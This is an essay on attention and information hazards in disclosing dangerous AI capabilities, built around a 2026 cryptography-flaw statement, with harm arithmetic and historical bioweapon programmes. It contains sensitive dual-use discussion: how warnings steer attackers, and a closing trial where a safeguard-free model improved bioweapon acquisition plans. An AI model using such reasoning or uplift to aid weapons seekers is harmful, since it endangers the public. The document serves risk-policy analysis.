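# Attention hazards: when pointing at a possibility is dangerous, and when it justifies silence about AI capabilities

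## What an attention hazard is

An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, even if the facts are already public and the speaker gives no method. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues the ways true information can do harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models before release, so they sometimes learn of a dangerous ability before anyone else does. They can then give the attention hazard as one reason for keeping quiet about it.

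Suppose such a company finds that an unreleased model can break something a great many people depend on. It doesn't intend to publish the method, but it must still decide whether to disclose that the model can do this. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American frontier developers, faced a very similar choice in 2026. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies wrote that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had reported them to the US government. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the weaknesses were in algorithms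 currently in use, and its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

A statement like that is a pointer, meaning it directs attention to a possibility without explaining how to achieve it. Banks and hospitals could learn from it that they should hurry, but anyone with a capable model and bad intentions could also learn that there was something to find.

### Data, ideas and attention

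Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, but usage varies. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked AI risks, uses "information hazards" to cover misinformation, which is nearly the opposite. An information hazard is also only a risk, so the harm may never happen, and the world may still be better off with the information. *What are information hazards?*, Convergence Analysis' explainer of Bostrom's paper, is useful on the difference between a risk of harm and harm overall.

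*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, still uses Bostrom's definition. But because almost any information could help somebody do harm, it narrows the definition to the "information hazard of concern", meaning information that a person could misapply with little or no modification to pose a broad threat to, for example, public health or national security.

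Bostrom also sorts hazards by what passes from one person to another. Three of his six kinds are directly relevant to a developer's choice, and the cryptography case can illustrate how they differ.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In cryptography, an example would be an attack written out so that a competent programmer could run it.

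An *idea hazard* is a risk that comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom suggests that the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. The cryptographic equivalent is the news that a trusted algorithm has a mathematical flaw. A good mathematician who had assumed the algorithm was sound now has a reason to spend a year looking for the flaw.

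An *attention hazard* can arise without new information. Suppose someone described the flaw years ago in a conference paper that hardly anybody read. A company that now holds a press conference about the paper discloses nothing new, but Bostrom claims that it can still raise the risk by drawing attention to the flaw.

### The search argument

Bostrom's reason is that there are countless ways of doing harm, and a large part of an adversary's job is finding out which are likely to work. Suppose a small group can think of two hundred methods but has the money and people to investigate only three properly. Public alarm about one method does not make it any easier to carry out, but it does give the group a reason to investigate that method first, because the people who sound the alarm have often compared the dangers already. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders get at concentrating on their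 worst weaknesses, the more an adversary can learn by watching them. If security experts talk mostly about viruses, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals.

This seems right as a description of how a pointer could do harm. But the virus example is hypothetical, and Bostrom's argument does not rest on a real case in which a warning sent an adversary in a new direction. The argument also depends on two conditions that can easily fail. The warning has to single out a possibility, since a list of a hundred ways to misuse AI leaves an adversary about where they started, and the adversary has to be someone who would not have found that possibility alone.

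*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the risk of sharing information depends a good deal on who the adversaries are. If they are few and highly skilled, people can share easily discovered information widely, since those adversaries probably have it already or soon will. Publicizing the same information is risky when adversaries are many and unskilled, because many of them would never have discovered it on their own.

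Pointing out a possibility can also help an adversary who already has the idea. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) brought attention hazards into machine learning, with voice cloning as its main example. A scammer may see at once how a cloned voice could be used but still have to persuade a superior that it is worth the money. A compelling claim from an authoritative third party can persuade the superior. The paper calls this "convincibility", and it makes a developer's statement carry more weight than an anonymous rumour.

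An adversary needs more than awareness of a capability to do harm with it. Ovadya and Whittlestone also ask whether adversaries can turn the capability into something usable, and whether they would find it worthwhile enough to keep using. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time, had existed for three years when they wrote, but nobody had built it into an easy-to-use product. They thought this made harmful use much less likely.

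Attention can also cause harm without an enemy. *Bioinfohazards*, a guide to discussing biological risks by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, points out that useful ideas pursued by clever people can also end in catastrophe if they draw enough attention and funding. Its best example is the fear about the pace of AI development and investment. A developer that announces a striking ability may be thinking about criminals, but perhaps it should think as hard about a rival laboratory that reads the announcement and reassigns a team to work on it.

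### New facts and neglected ones

Telling people that something is possible can create an idea hazard or an attention hazard, depending on what they could already have known. Bostrom classes the mere demonstration that something can be done, such as building a nuclear bomb, as an idea hazard. This fits because a first demonstration gives outsiders a fact they did not have. If proof of the possibility had already been published but gone unnoticed, telling people about it would have created an attention hazard. Whether a result has gone unnoticed also depends on the audience, since one that every cryptographer knows may be new to a criminal gang.

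Silence about a possibility delays others from noticing it by at most the rediscovery time, which is how long they would take to notice it if nobody pointed at it. When the possibility rests on a new fact, silence keeps that fact from people until somebody else discovers it. When the fact is already public, silence withholds no information, and one curious person may need only an afternoon to notice the possibility.

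After one credible report of an idea, repeating it adds little to the idea hazard but can keep increasing the attention hazard, because, as Bostrom observes, further discussion makes an idea more salient. Someone accused of revealing an idea can therefore fairly reply that it was already public, but that is a poor defense for having drawn more attention to it.

Most announcements about AI mix the two, because someone has usually already written about a weaker version of the ability. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's model could find flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic algorithms, as well as mistakes in the code that implements them. By December, the general ability had been public for four months. The joint statement added that cryptography protecting the internet had such flaws, and that two companies had each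 found some, which suggests that a third could.

Even that part soon stopped being new. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, alluded to the discoveries in a notice telling those who run national security systems to change their encryption at once. The *Financial Times* reported the companies' involvement on Thursday, 3 December, and the companies confirmed the story on Saturday. If Constantin has the order of events right, the claim that unreleased AI models were behind the warning was new information on Thursday, but by Saturday repeating it mainly drew attention to it and gave it authority.

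A pointer can also reveal more than intended. The two companies ruled out any effect on the post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers and which use different mathematics. That reassures defenders about the replacement the government wants them to install, but it also lets attackers exclude those standards from their search.

### Four things a developer can reveal

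A developer can be open about some things and silent about others. Writing about AI in 2017, Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of them a matter of degree, and he treated openness about capabilities separately from openness about science, source code or data. With a dangerous ability, four things are worth keeping apart:

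- *That the capability exists.* This is the pointer in its barest form, and it carries an idea hazard or an attention hazard according to what is already public.
- *How strong it is*, which includes how reliably the model succeeds, at what cost and against which targets. Defenders need this to judge how urgent the matter is, and attackers to judge whether to bother. The date and duration of a discovery belong here as well, since they would give a rival some idea of how much effort to budget. That may be why Anthropic and OpenAI kept their exact timelines to themselves.
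- *How the developer reached it.* This covers the attack or design itself and, separately, the training or prompting that led the model to it. The hazard is mostly one of data.
- *Access to it.* Someone who can use the model may need neither the idea nor the details. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this a product hazard: software that people can use directly for harm, even if they have little skill or only a weak motive.

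It would be a mistake to read the list as a ladder that a developer climbs one rung at a time. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, noted in July that Anthropic had published its attacks while the model that produced them was still unreleased, so outsiders had the method without the access. The reverse is possible too, when a developer releases a model without mentioning, or without knowing, what it can do. Anthropic's July publication and the joint statement in December differ at nearly every point:

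| | What Anthropic revealed in July 2026 | What Anthropic and OpenAI revealed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Flaws in two named algorithms: HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a cut-down version of the cipher AES | Flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, with no algorithm named |
| Strength | A significant weakening of HAWK; no effect on production systems | No immediate threat to the public |
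| Method | Both attacks, and an account of the research process | Nothing |
| Access to the model | None for the general public | None for the general public |

The July attacks threatened no production system, so publishing them carried little risk and let other cryptographers check the work. In December, however, the algorithms were in service.

### A catalogue without weights

In his 2011 paper, Bostrom lists ways in which information can do harm. He leaves aside how common or serious these harms are and how they compare with the benefits, which must be considered before reaching a considered view on policy. The paper therefore does not show which of the four a developer should withhold, and Bostrom did not write it for that purpose.

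Bostrom's own remarks give little support to secrecy. He writes that in many cases "the best response is no response", meaning that people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist. The benefits of information may be so large that people invest too little in it even after counting every hazard, and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. When a hazard does call for action, it may be enough to put less effort into spreading the information or to present it in another format, and sometimes the remedy is to provide more information. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on what insiders gain from secrecy.

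So calling something an information hazard identifies a possible harm, which still has to be weighed. People do not always do this. Crawford and colleagues complain that calling out "Info hazard!" can end a discussion by fiat, because the person who says it cannot explain why if the reasons might also be hazardous.

Ovadya and Whittlestone noticed that avoiding one hazard can make another worse, which makes the hazards harder to weigh. Their typology has product, data and attention hazards but no separate idea hazard, so they would class the idea of using voice cloning for phishing as an attention hazard. One way to contain it is to be very careful about describing malicious uses to journalists. But without public concern, technology platforms may not prioritise tools that detect cloned voices, and telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number. Researchers who keep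 quiet for fear of alerting scammers may then leave the cloning software as dangerous as before, because nobody is building a defence against it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had reason to speak publicly in December. They wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and defenders can use that time only if somebody tells them. The companies had moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years out to the first half of 2027, and they urged everyone else to take the steps the NSA had laid out.

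## Estimating how much harm a pointer adds

Simple arithmetic can illustrate Bostrom's search argument. Suppose an adversary has a list of k possible paths, exactly one works, and all look equally promising. The working path is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the adversary needs (k + 1)/2 tries on average to find it. With 200 paths, that is 100.5 tries. A warning that narrows the list to 5 paths cuts the average to 3.

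Hardly anyone would make a hundred tries, though, so the chance of finding the path before giving up is probably more useful. A group that can investigate only three paths has a 1.5% chance of finding the right one among 200 and a 60% chance among 5. Individuals also tend to give up early. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how long a lone attacker would keep working on a biological weapon. Of those who lasted a month, about 32% would last three months and 4% would last two years. If each path took a month to check, even someone who lasted two years would have checked only 24 of the 200.

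An adversary also has to consider that there may be nothing to find. Someone who gives one-in-ten odds that any of the 200 paths works, and who can make only three tries, would estimate a 0.15% chance of success. News that one of the paths works raises that to 1.5%, even if it gives no clue which one. The news doesn't shorten the search, but it may persuade the adversary to start. The joint statement of December 2026 was mostly this kind of news, since it named no algorithm.

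The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that all paths look equally promising. Real adversaries start with their best guess. If they correctly give one path a 50% chance of being right, the expected number of tries is already down to 51. A warning that names their favourite saves them no tries, because they would have started there anyway.

### From tries to attacks

To get from tries to harm, a developer needs to know how many people might act on the pointer and how soon they would have had the idea themselves. A rough estimate multiplies four inputs:

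Added successes = able actors × rise in the chance that each chooses this path × chance of success once chosen × share of the period gained

The last input is the rediscovery time divided by the period under study. If attackers would have noticed the possibility after 6 months anyway, the pointer is responsible for extra attacks only in the first 6 months of a 24-month period. (This assumes that people who notice something for themselves are as keen on it as people who heard about it from a frontier developer, which may be wrong.)

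The first of two cases, both with illustrative numbers, is a weapon that is hard to build. Twenty actors have the skill and money to attempt it. Each has a 5% chance of trying within 24 months, which a warning raises to 15%. Only 2% of attempts succeed, and without the warning the actors would have noticed the possibility after 6 months. The warning therefore adds 20 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 6/24 = 0.01 successful attacks, or one for every hundred such warnings.

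Another example is an easy cyberattack that 10,000 actors could carry out. The warning raises each actor's chance of choosing it from 0.1% to 1%, and 30% of attempts succeed. Without the warning, the actors would have noticed the possibility after 3 months. The warning therefore adds 10,000 × 0.009 × 0.30 × 3/24, or about 3.4 successful attacks.

These figures count attacks, so a developer still has to multiply them by the damage each attack does. The hard weapon adds more expected harm if one successful attack with it would do more than about 340 times the damage of one successful cyberattack. That is easy to believe of a weapon that could start an epidemic. Righetti put the current risk of lone attackers starting an epidemic at about 0.15% a year, or 2,000 expected deaths, with a range from 146 to 35,000. On those figures, a warning that doubled the rate of attempts for six months would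 add about 1,000 expected deaths.

It is much less clear whether any warning has such an effect. Righetti thinks media coverage could inspire copycats, as some studies suggest it does with suicides and public shootings. But he points out that COVID-19 apparently did not make biological weapons more salient to al-Qaeda or ISIS.

The cyberattack estimate probably leaves out repeated attempts, since one criminal can attack many targets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks, and each includes the number of attempts an actor makes in a year. If each added attacker attacked ten targets, 3.4 successes would become 34.

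### How much defenders have to prevent

The developer then subtracts the attacks that defenders prevent only because they were warned. Defenders can also notice a danger themselves, so they might have prevented some attacks without the warning.

Defenders may need to stop only a small share of attacks to cancel the harm a pointer adds. In the cyberattack case, 30 attacks succeed over the 24 months if someone publishes the pointer. About 26.6 succeed if nobody does, because the attackers notice the possibility themselves after 3 months. The pointer therefore adds about 3.4 attacks, and warned defenders cancel that harm if they stop about 11% of the 30. For the hard weapon, they would have to stop about 17%.

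In general, the break-even share equals the share of the period gained, multiplied by the rise in the chance of choosing the path and divided by the new chance. So it can never exceed the share of the period gained. If attackers would have noticed within a day, almost any useful response from defenders makes the pointer worthwhile. If they would not have noticed at all in the 24 months, defenders would have to stop 90% of the cyberattacks, or 67% of the attacks with the hard weapon, to break even.

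Delay makes this harder. If defences against the cyberattack took a year to install, half the attacks would already have happened, and defenders would need to stop over 22% of the rest.

### Which input matters most

The inputs are multiplied together, so doubling any one of them doubles the estimate. The input people are least sure about therefore changes the estimate most. The table varies one input at a time. Its ranges, like the starting numbers, are illustrative.

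| Input | Hard weapon | Added successes | Easy cyberattack | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able actors | 10 to 40 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 3,000 to 30,000 | 1.0 to 10 |
| Rise in chance of choosing it | 2 to 20 points | 0.002 to 0.02 | 0.1 to 3 points | 0.4 to 11 |
| Chance of success | 0.2% to 10% | 0.001 to 0.05 | 15% to 60% | 1.7 to 6.8 |
| Rediscovery time | 2 to 24 months | 0.003 to 0.04 | 1 day to 12 months | 0.04 to 13.5 |

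The estimate for the hard weapon depends most on the chance of success. That fits Righetti's interviews, in which experts disagreed strongly about how many people could make a known virus in a laboratory. The estimate for the cyberattack depends most on rediscovery time.

The ranking for the hard weapon depends on starting with twenty actors who already want a weapon of some kind. Righetti instead starts with everyone who has the ability, about 89,000 people worldwide, and then estimates how many would try. For the most expert group, the estimate is 0.3 per million people a year, with a range from 0.03 to 3. Intent is the most uncertain input in this approach, and Righetti expects it to be harder to narrow through further research than the other inputs.

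Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and 0.01 and 3.4 deserve even less trust. The estimate is more useful for finding which input two people disagree about.

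### Rediscovery time

Software flaws used to stay secret for a long time. Ablon and Bogart studied a stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) for RAND in 2017. The chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within a year was 5.7%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. CyberScoop reported 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate in a different dataset, 12.7% overall. For the Chrome browser and the Android operating system, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, so people seem to have rediscovered a flaw either quickly or not for a long while.

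If the rate were 5.7% a year, a flaw would stay secret for nearly all of the 24 months, and the pointer in the cyberattack case would add about 25 successes instead of 3.4.

AI tools have changed this, at least for code that anyone can inspect. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April, the developer Willy Tarreau said that the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most were correct, and the list now received duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before. Bagnall (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that people report maybe a third of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba more than once. Under the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* policy, anyone who finds a bug with AI must now treat it as public,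 because several researchers often find such bugs on the same day, but must still not publish a reproducer, the code that triggers the bug.

If attackers are that quick, the pointer in the cyberattack case adds only 0.04 successes. But I would not apply the one-day figure to a frontier developer. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, blamed the duplicates on researchers running the same AI tools against the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. A developer testing an unreleased model has a tool outsiders cannot run, so the rediscovery time depends more on how soon others get a comparable one.

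AI also makes a pointer more useful to whoever hears it. Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, which matters most for opportunists with little skill. That could raise both the chance that an attack succeeds and the number of actors able to carry one out, even as rediscovery time falls.

### Who is listening, and what they lack

Rediscovery time also differs between attackers, so Lewis and colleagues' distinction between a few skilled adversaries and many unskilled ones greatly affects the estimate. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 cyberattackers would notice the possibility within a day and the other 9,900 would not notice it within the 24 months. The pointer then adds almost 27 successes. Someone who had measured only the experts' rediscovery time would have predicted 0.04.

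Lewis and colleagues also argue that when an attack needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. If an attack has four steps, with a 90%, 80%, 50% and 5% chance of success, an attacker has a 1.8% chance of completing all four. Removing the easiest step raises that to 2%, while removing the hardest raises it to 36%. A pointer supplies the idea of trying, so it is most dangerous when attackers lack the idea. If they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down, a pointer leaves the main obstacle in place.

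The hardest piece can change, however, and Lewis and colleagues advise considering the future hazard as well as the present one. Righetti estimates that if AI systems became good at coaching people through laboratory work and planning, the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. Since nobody can take a pointer back, one that was nearly harmless when few could use it would then have eleven times as many potential users.

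Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. For the hard weapon, suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 0.2%, 2% or 20%. The middle value gives 0.01 added successes, but the average, 7.4%, gives 0.037. A developer who uses only the best guess will therefore tend to understate the harm. To avoid this, Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they give each input a range and draw from those ranges many times.

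The benefits of a warning are uncertain too, and caution can prolong a mistaken fear. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because there was no known antitoxin. As a result, fewer groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues take this as a sign that too much caution can hinder risk assessment, and they consider information that clarifies a hazard very valuable.

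### Does a bare claim help attackers or defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that decide whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They had in mind papers, code and trained models, so it isn't obvious that the factors apply to a bare statement that a capability exists.

To judge how much research would help attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. They also ask whether attackers would read and understand the research, whether it is enough to act on, and whether attackers could turn defensive knowledge into an attack. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

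Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If attackers would take 12 months to notice the cyberattack themselves, but a rival will announce it in 3, counting the rival gives 3.4 added successes and ignoring it gives 13.5. I think ignoring the rival is right as a general policy, since otherwise every laboratory could use the others as an excuse to publish. I find it harder to agree when the rival's announcement has a known date, because silence after that date protects nobody.

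Most of the attacker factors apply to a bare claim, though with unusual values. A criminal who would never finish a technical paper can understand one sentence in a newspaper. But that sentence provides almost none of what an attack requires, so the Goldilocks zone shifts to more skilled people, who could work out the method once they knew it existed. Capable AI models may extend the zone back to less skilled people by doing some of that work for them.

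The defender factors apply less evenly. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the danger, how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A bare claim helps defenders almost entirely by alerting them, so it helps little if they already knew. They must also be able to act on the alert without the details. Hearing that some algorithm is broken is enough for an attacker to start looking, but a defender can't write a patch without knowing which one. In December the defenders could replace the old cryptography wholesale without knowing the flaw.

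Often no such replacement is available. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand. They expect many misuses of AI to be similarly hard to fix, because these misuses exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

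That conclusion leaves out the non-security benefits of research, and it does not settle the balance for any particular capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but leaves open the wider question of how to steer the balance towards safety. For a bare claim, the balance depends heavily on whether defenders have a remedy they can use without knowing the method. If they don't, there may be almost no prevented attacks to subtract.

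## What happened when warnings reached attackers

Bostrom's search argument predicts that a public warning can lead adversaries to a weapon they would otherwise have overlooked. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, described this happening in a message to a colleague on 15 April 1999. He wrote that, despite the extreme danger of biological weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy did this by repeatedly voicing the fear that such weapons were simple to produce from easily available materials.

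Lewis and colleagues present it as settled that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. They also cite an older case, in which a treaty against germ warfare inspired Japan to pursue it. Both accounts are less certain than a one-sentence summary suggests. Neither covers what the attacker did after taking notice, and most of the harm depends on that.

### Al-Qaeda's "Yogurt" programme

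Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American invasion. Zawahiri had written to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, and the seller claimed the computers came from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reconstruct what followed the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy.

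In May 1999 Zawahiri and Atif started a chemical and biological programme, code-named "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The 9/11 Commission later put the cost of the September 2001 attacks at $400,000 to $500,000. So whatever effect the warnings had on Zawahiri's thinking, they initially led the group to budget at most 1% of what it spent on one conventional plot.

Zawahiri knew he lacked the skill, and in the same message he called finding a specialist the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward. The group found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who tried in Europe to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and vaccines against it. He got neither, and complained about how little money he had. Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and attitude, dismissed him in 2000.

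His replacement was Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree in science. Sufaat came to al-Qaeda through Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in Southeast Asia, and continued the work at a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He then went to Indonesia and approached a Jemaah Islamiyah leader's relative, who worked at a microbiology institute, about restarting the work there, but the relative refused. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December, about two and a half years after the programme began. No public evidence shows that the programme produced a usable weapon.

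### What drew Zawahiri's notice

Zawahiri did not say which warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he was referring to a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

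George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, says instead that al-Qaeda became interested after March 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. If Tenet is right, the group had its idea more than two years before Cohen picked up the sugar. The attack was front-page news around the world, so no official could have kept al-Qaeda from hearing of it.

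Other dates also fit poorly with Zawahiri's version. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, which suggests that it wanted some weapon of mass destruction long before the message. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center reports that al-Qaeda escalated its chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, so that work must have started before the escalation.

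These accounts can be reconciled. Al-Qaeda may have wanted a spectacular weapon for years, noticed Aum's attack, and turned seriously to germs only when American officials kept talking about them. In that case the warnings brought the programme forward, perhaps by a few months and perhaps by years. How much blame they deserve depends on the rediscovery time, which nobody can now measure.

Zawahiri was also advocating for the programme to the man whose support he needed, and the enemy's fear was a good argument for it. This is very close to what Ovadya and Whittlestone call convincibility. The message is therefore better evidence that warnings helped win support for the programme than that they inspired it.

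One sentence from one man is not enough to support a general rule of silence. Many groups seem to have heard the same warnings and done nothing, and they had no reason to write a memo about it. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, found relatively little evidence of past terrorist interest in biological agents. The record may also be missing attackers who did get an idea from a warning, since attackers rarely write down where their ideas came from and reporters rarely get hold of their computers.

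Zawahiri was also impressed by a largely false claim, that these weapons were simple to make. His own programme showed that they were not. Some of the damage therefore came from exaggeration, which falls outside Bostrom's definition. A warning that germ weapons were dangerous but very hard to make would still have given hospitals a reason to prepare, and it would have given Zawahiri much less reason to start a programme.

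The COVID-19 pandemic drew far more attention to the potential of biological weapons than a bag of sugar did. Harmouch disputes Righetti's view that al-Qaeda took little notice, citing the group's own publications. Its commentary dwelt on ruined economies and on armies pinned down by an invisible enemy, and books by senior figures in 2022 and 2023 urged followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction. These publications are good evidence that al-Qaeda was paying attention, but much weaker evidence that it had a weapons programme, because a book costs less than a laboratory and can frighten people even if no laboratory exists.

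### The Geneva Protocol and Japan

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to Lewis and colleagues, who cite the biological-weapons historian W. Seth Carus, Japan concluded from the ban that Western powers thought germ weapons useful, and this inspired the Japanese programme.

Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, is more careful. He writes only that "It is said" that Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who founded the programme, first became convinced of the need for biological weapons when countries signed the Protocol, and he cites no document for this.

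That may be true of Ishii, but he did not establish his laboratory until 1932, seven years after the signing. He had first spent two years touring American and European research facilities, which could have given him the same idea. By 1932 Japan had also occupied northeastern China, where he could experiment on prisoners in secret. The treaty also gave him little new information. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) describes a German campaign of biological sabotage during the First World War, so a government that followed military affairs already had an example. If the Protocol did any harm, it did so by attracting attention to these weapons, and it is hard to see how diplomats could have banned them without mentioning them.

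Unlike al-Qaeda, Japan gave the idea enormous resources. Ishii's network had 10,045 staff by the end of 1939. Its attack on the city of Ningbo in October 1940 killed 106 people, the highest toll in that series of attacks on Chinese cities. Tsuneishi still judges it a military failure, given the heavy bombers the army risked. A few months later, Ishii admitted to his superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought".

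The defenders were also learning. When aircraft dropped infected material on Jinhua a month after Ningbo, people collected it, a local hospital examined it, and no plague broke out. In 1941 Changde kept its casualties in single figures. During the Zhejiang campaign of 1942, Japanese troops overran an area their own side had contaminated, and a captured medic reported more than 10,000 casualties and 1,700 deaths among the troops. The Japanese army's general staff lost all confidence in the weapons. There is no agreed count of the Chinese dead.

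The programme was still harmful. Records show that 850 people had died in its experiments by July 1943, and specialists widely accept a figure of 3,000 for those killed at its main site by 1945. Carus writes that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, most of them civilians. An estimate of harm that multiplies attempts by the chance of a successful attack would miss the people Ishii's staff killed while trying to build a working weapon, and would understate the harm from any state that experiments on prisoners.

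### Why attention seldom became capability

Aum Shinrikyo gives a sceptic the least cause for worry, because it had nearly everything that Zawahiri lacked and still fell far short of mass destruction. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Peter Bergen describes a cult with tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, which recruited among Japan's best students and scientists. When it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it had only a harmless strain used for making vaccines. Its sarin attack on a crowded subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

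Although the Islamic State had territory to tax and about 30,000 fighters, it produced only low-concentration mustard gas between 2015 and 2017. Several would-be terrorists have tried to make the poison ricin since 2001, but none of those Bergen describes deployed it.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge. A written laboratory procedure leaves out much of what its author does without thinking, such as recognising that a culture looks wrong or guessing which of ten small deviations spoiled a batch. People learn these skills by repeating the work next to someone who already has them. A complex weapon requires several such skills, which one person rarely has. Pita and Gunaratna point out that the American and Soviet programmes had outstanding teams from many disciplines, yet some of their lines of research still failed.

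A terrorist group without these skills has to recruit someone who has them, and each attempt can fail. Al-Qaeda approached one specialist who could not get the materials, another who was underqualified, and a third who refused. A group in hiding also can't ask a neighbouring laboratory for help when an experiment fails.

The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 fit the explanation well. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher on biological weapons with access to secure laboratories, had sent them. He had years of practice and already knew that anthrax was dangerous.

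Harmouch denies that al-Qaeda failed because it was incapable. She writes that Rauf Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains, and that only the invasion stopped them. She quotes a former CIA officer who called the group's work on weapons of mass destruction methodical and professional, and she credits two decades of arrests, raids and surveillance with preventing an attack. Pita and Gunaratna, who interviewed members of the intelligence service that questioned Ahmed, say that he failed to obtain a dangerous strain. But they note that a US commission in 2005 judged the programme further along than intelligence agencies had thought.

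The public record can't settle this dispute, though Aum's failure counts against Harmouch, since no invasion interrupted the cult's anthrax work. The answer matters because a lack of skill would keep the chance of success low until something supplied the skill, whereas if policing was the obstacle, as Harmouch argues, the chance rises wherever policing weakens. She believes policing has weakened badly since Western forces left Afghanistan and parts of Africa.

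### Whether AI now supplies the skill

AI could in principle act as the experienced colleague whom a terrorist group can't recruit. Researchers have tested this in two rather different ways.

In a trial that Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model without its usual safeguards scored 63%.

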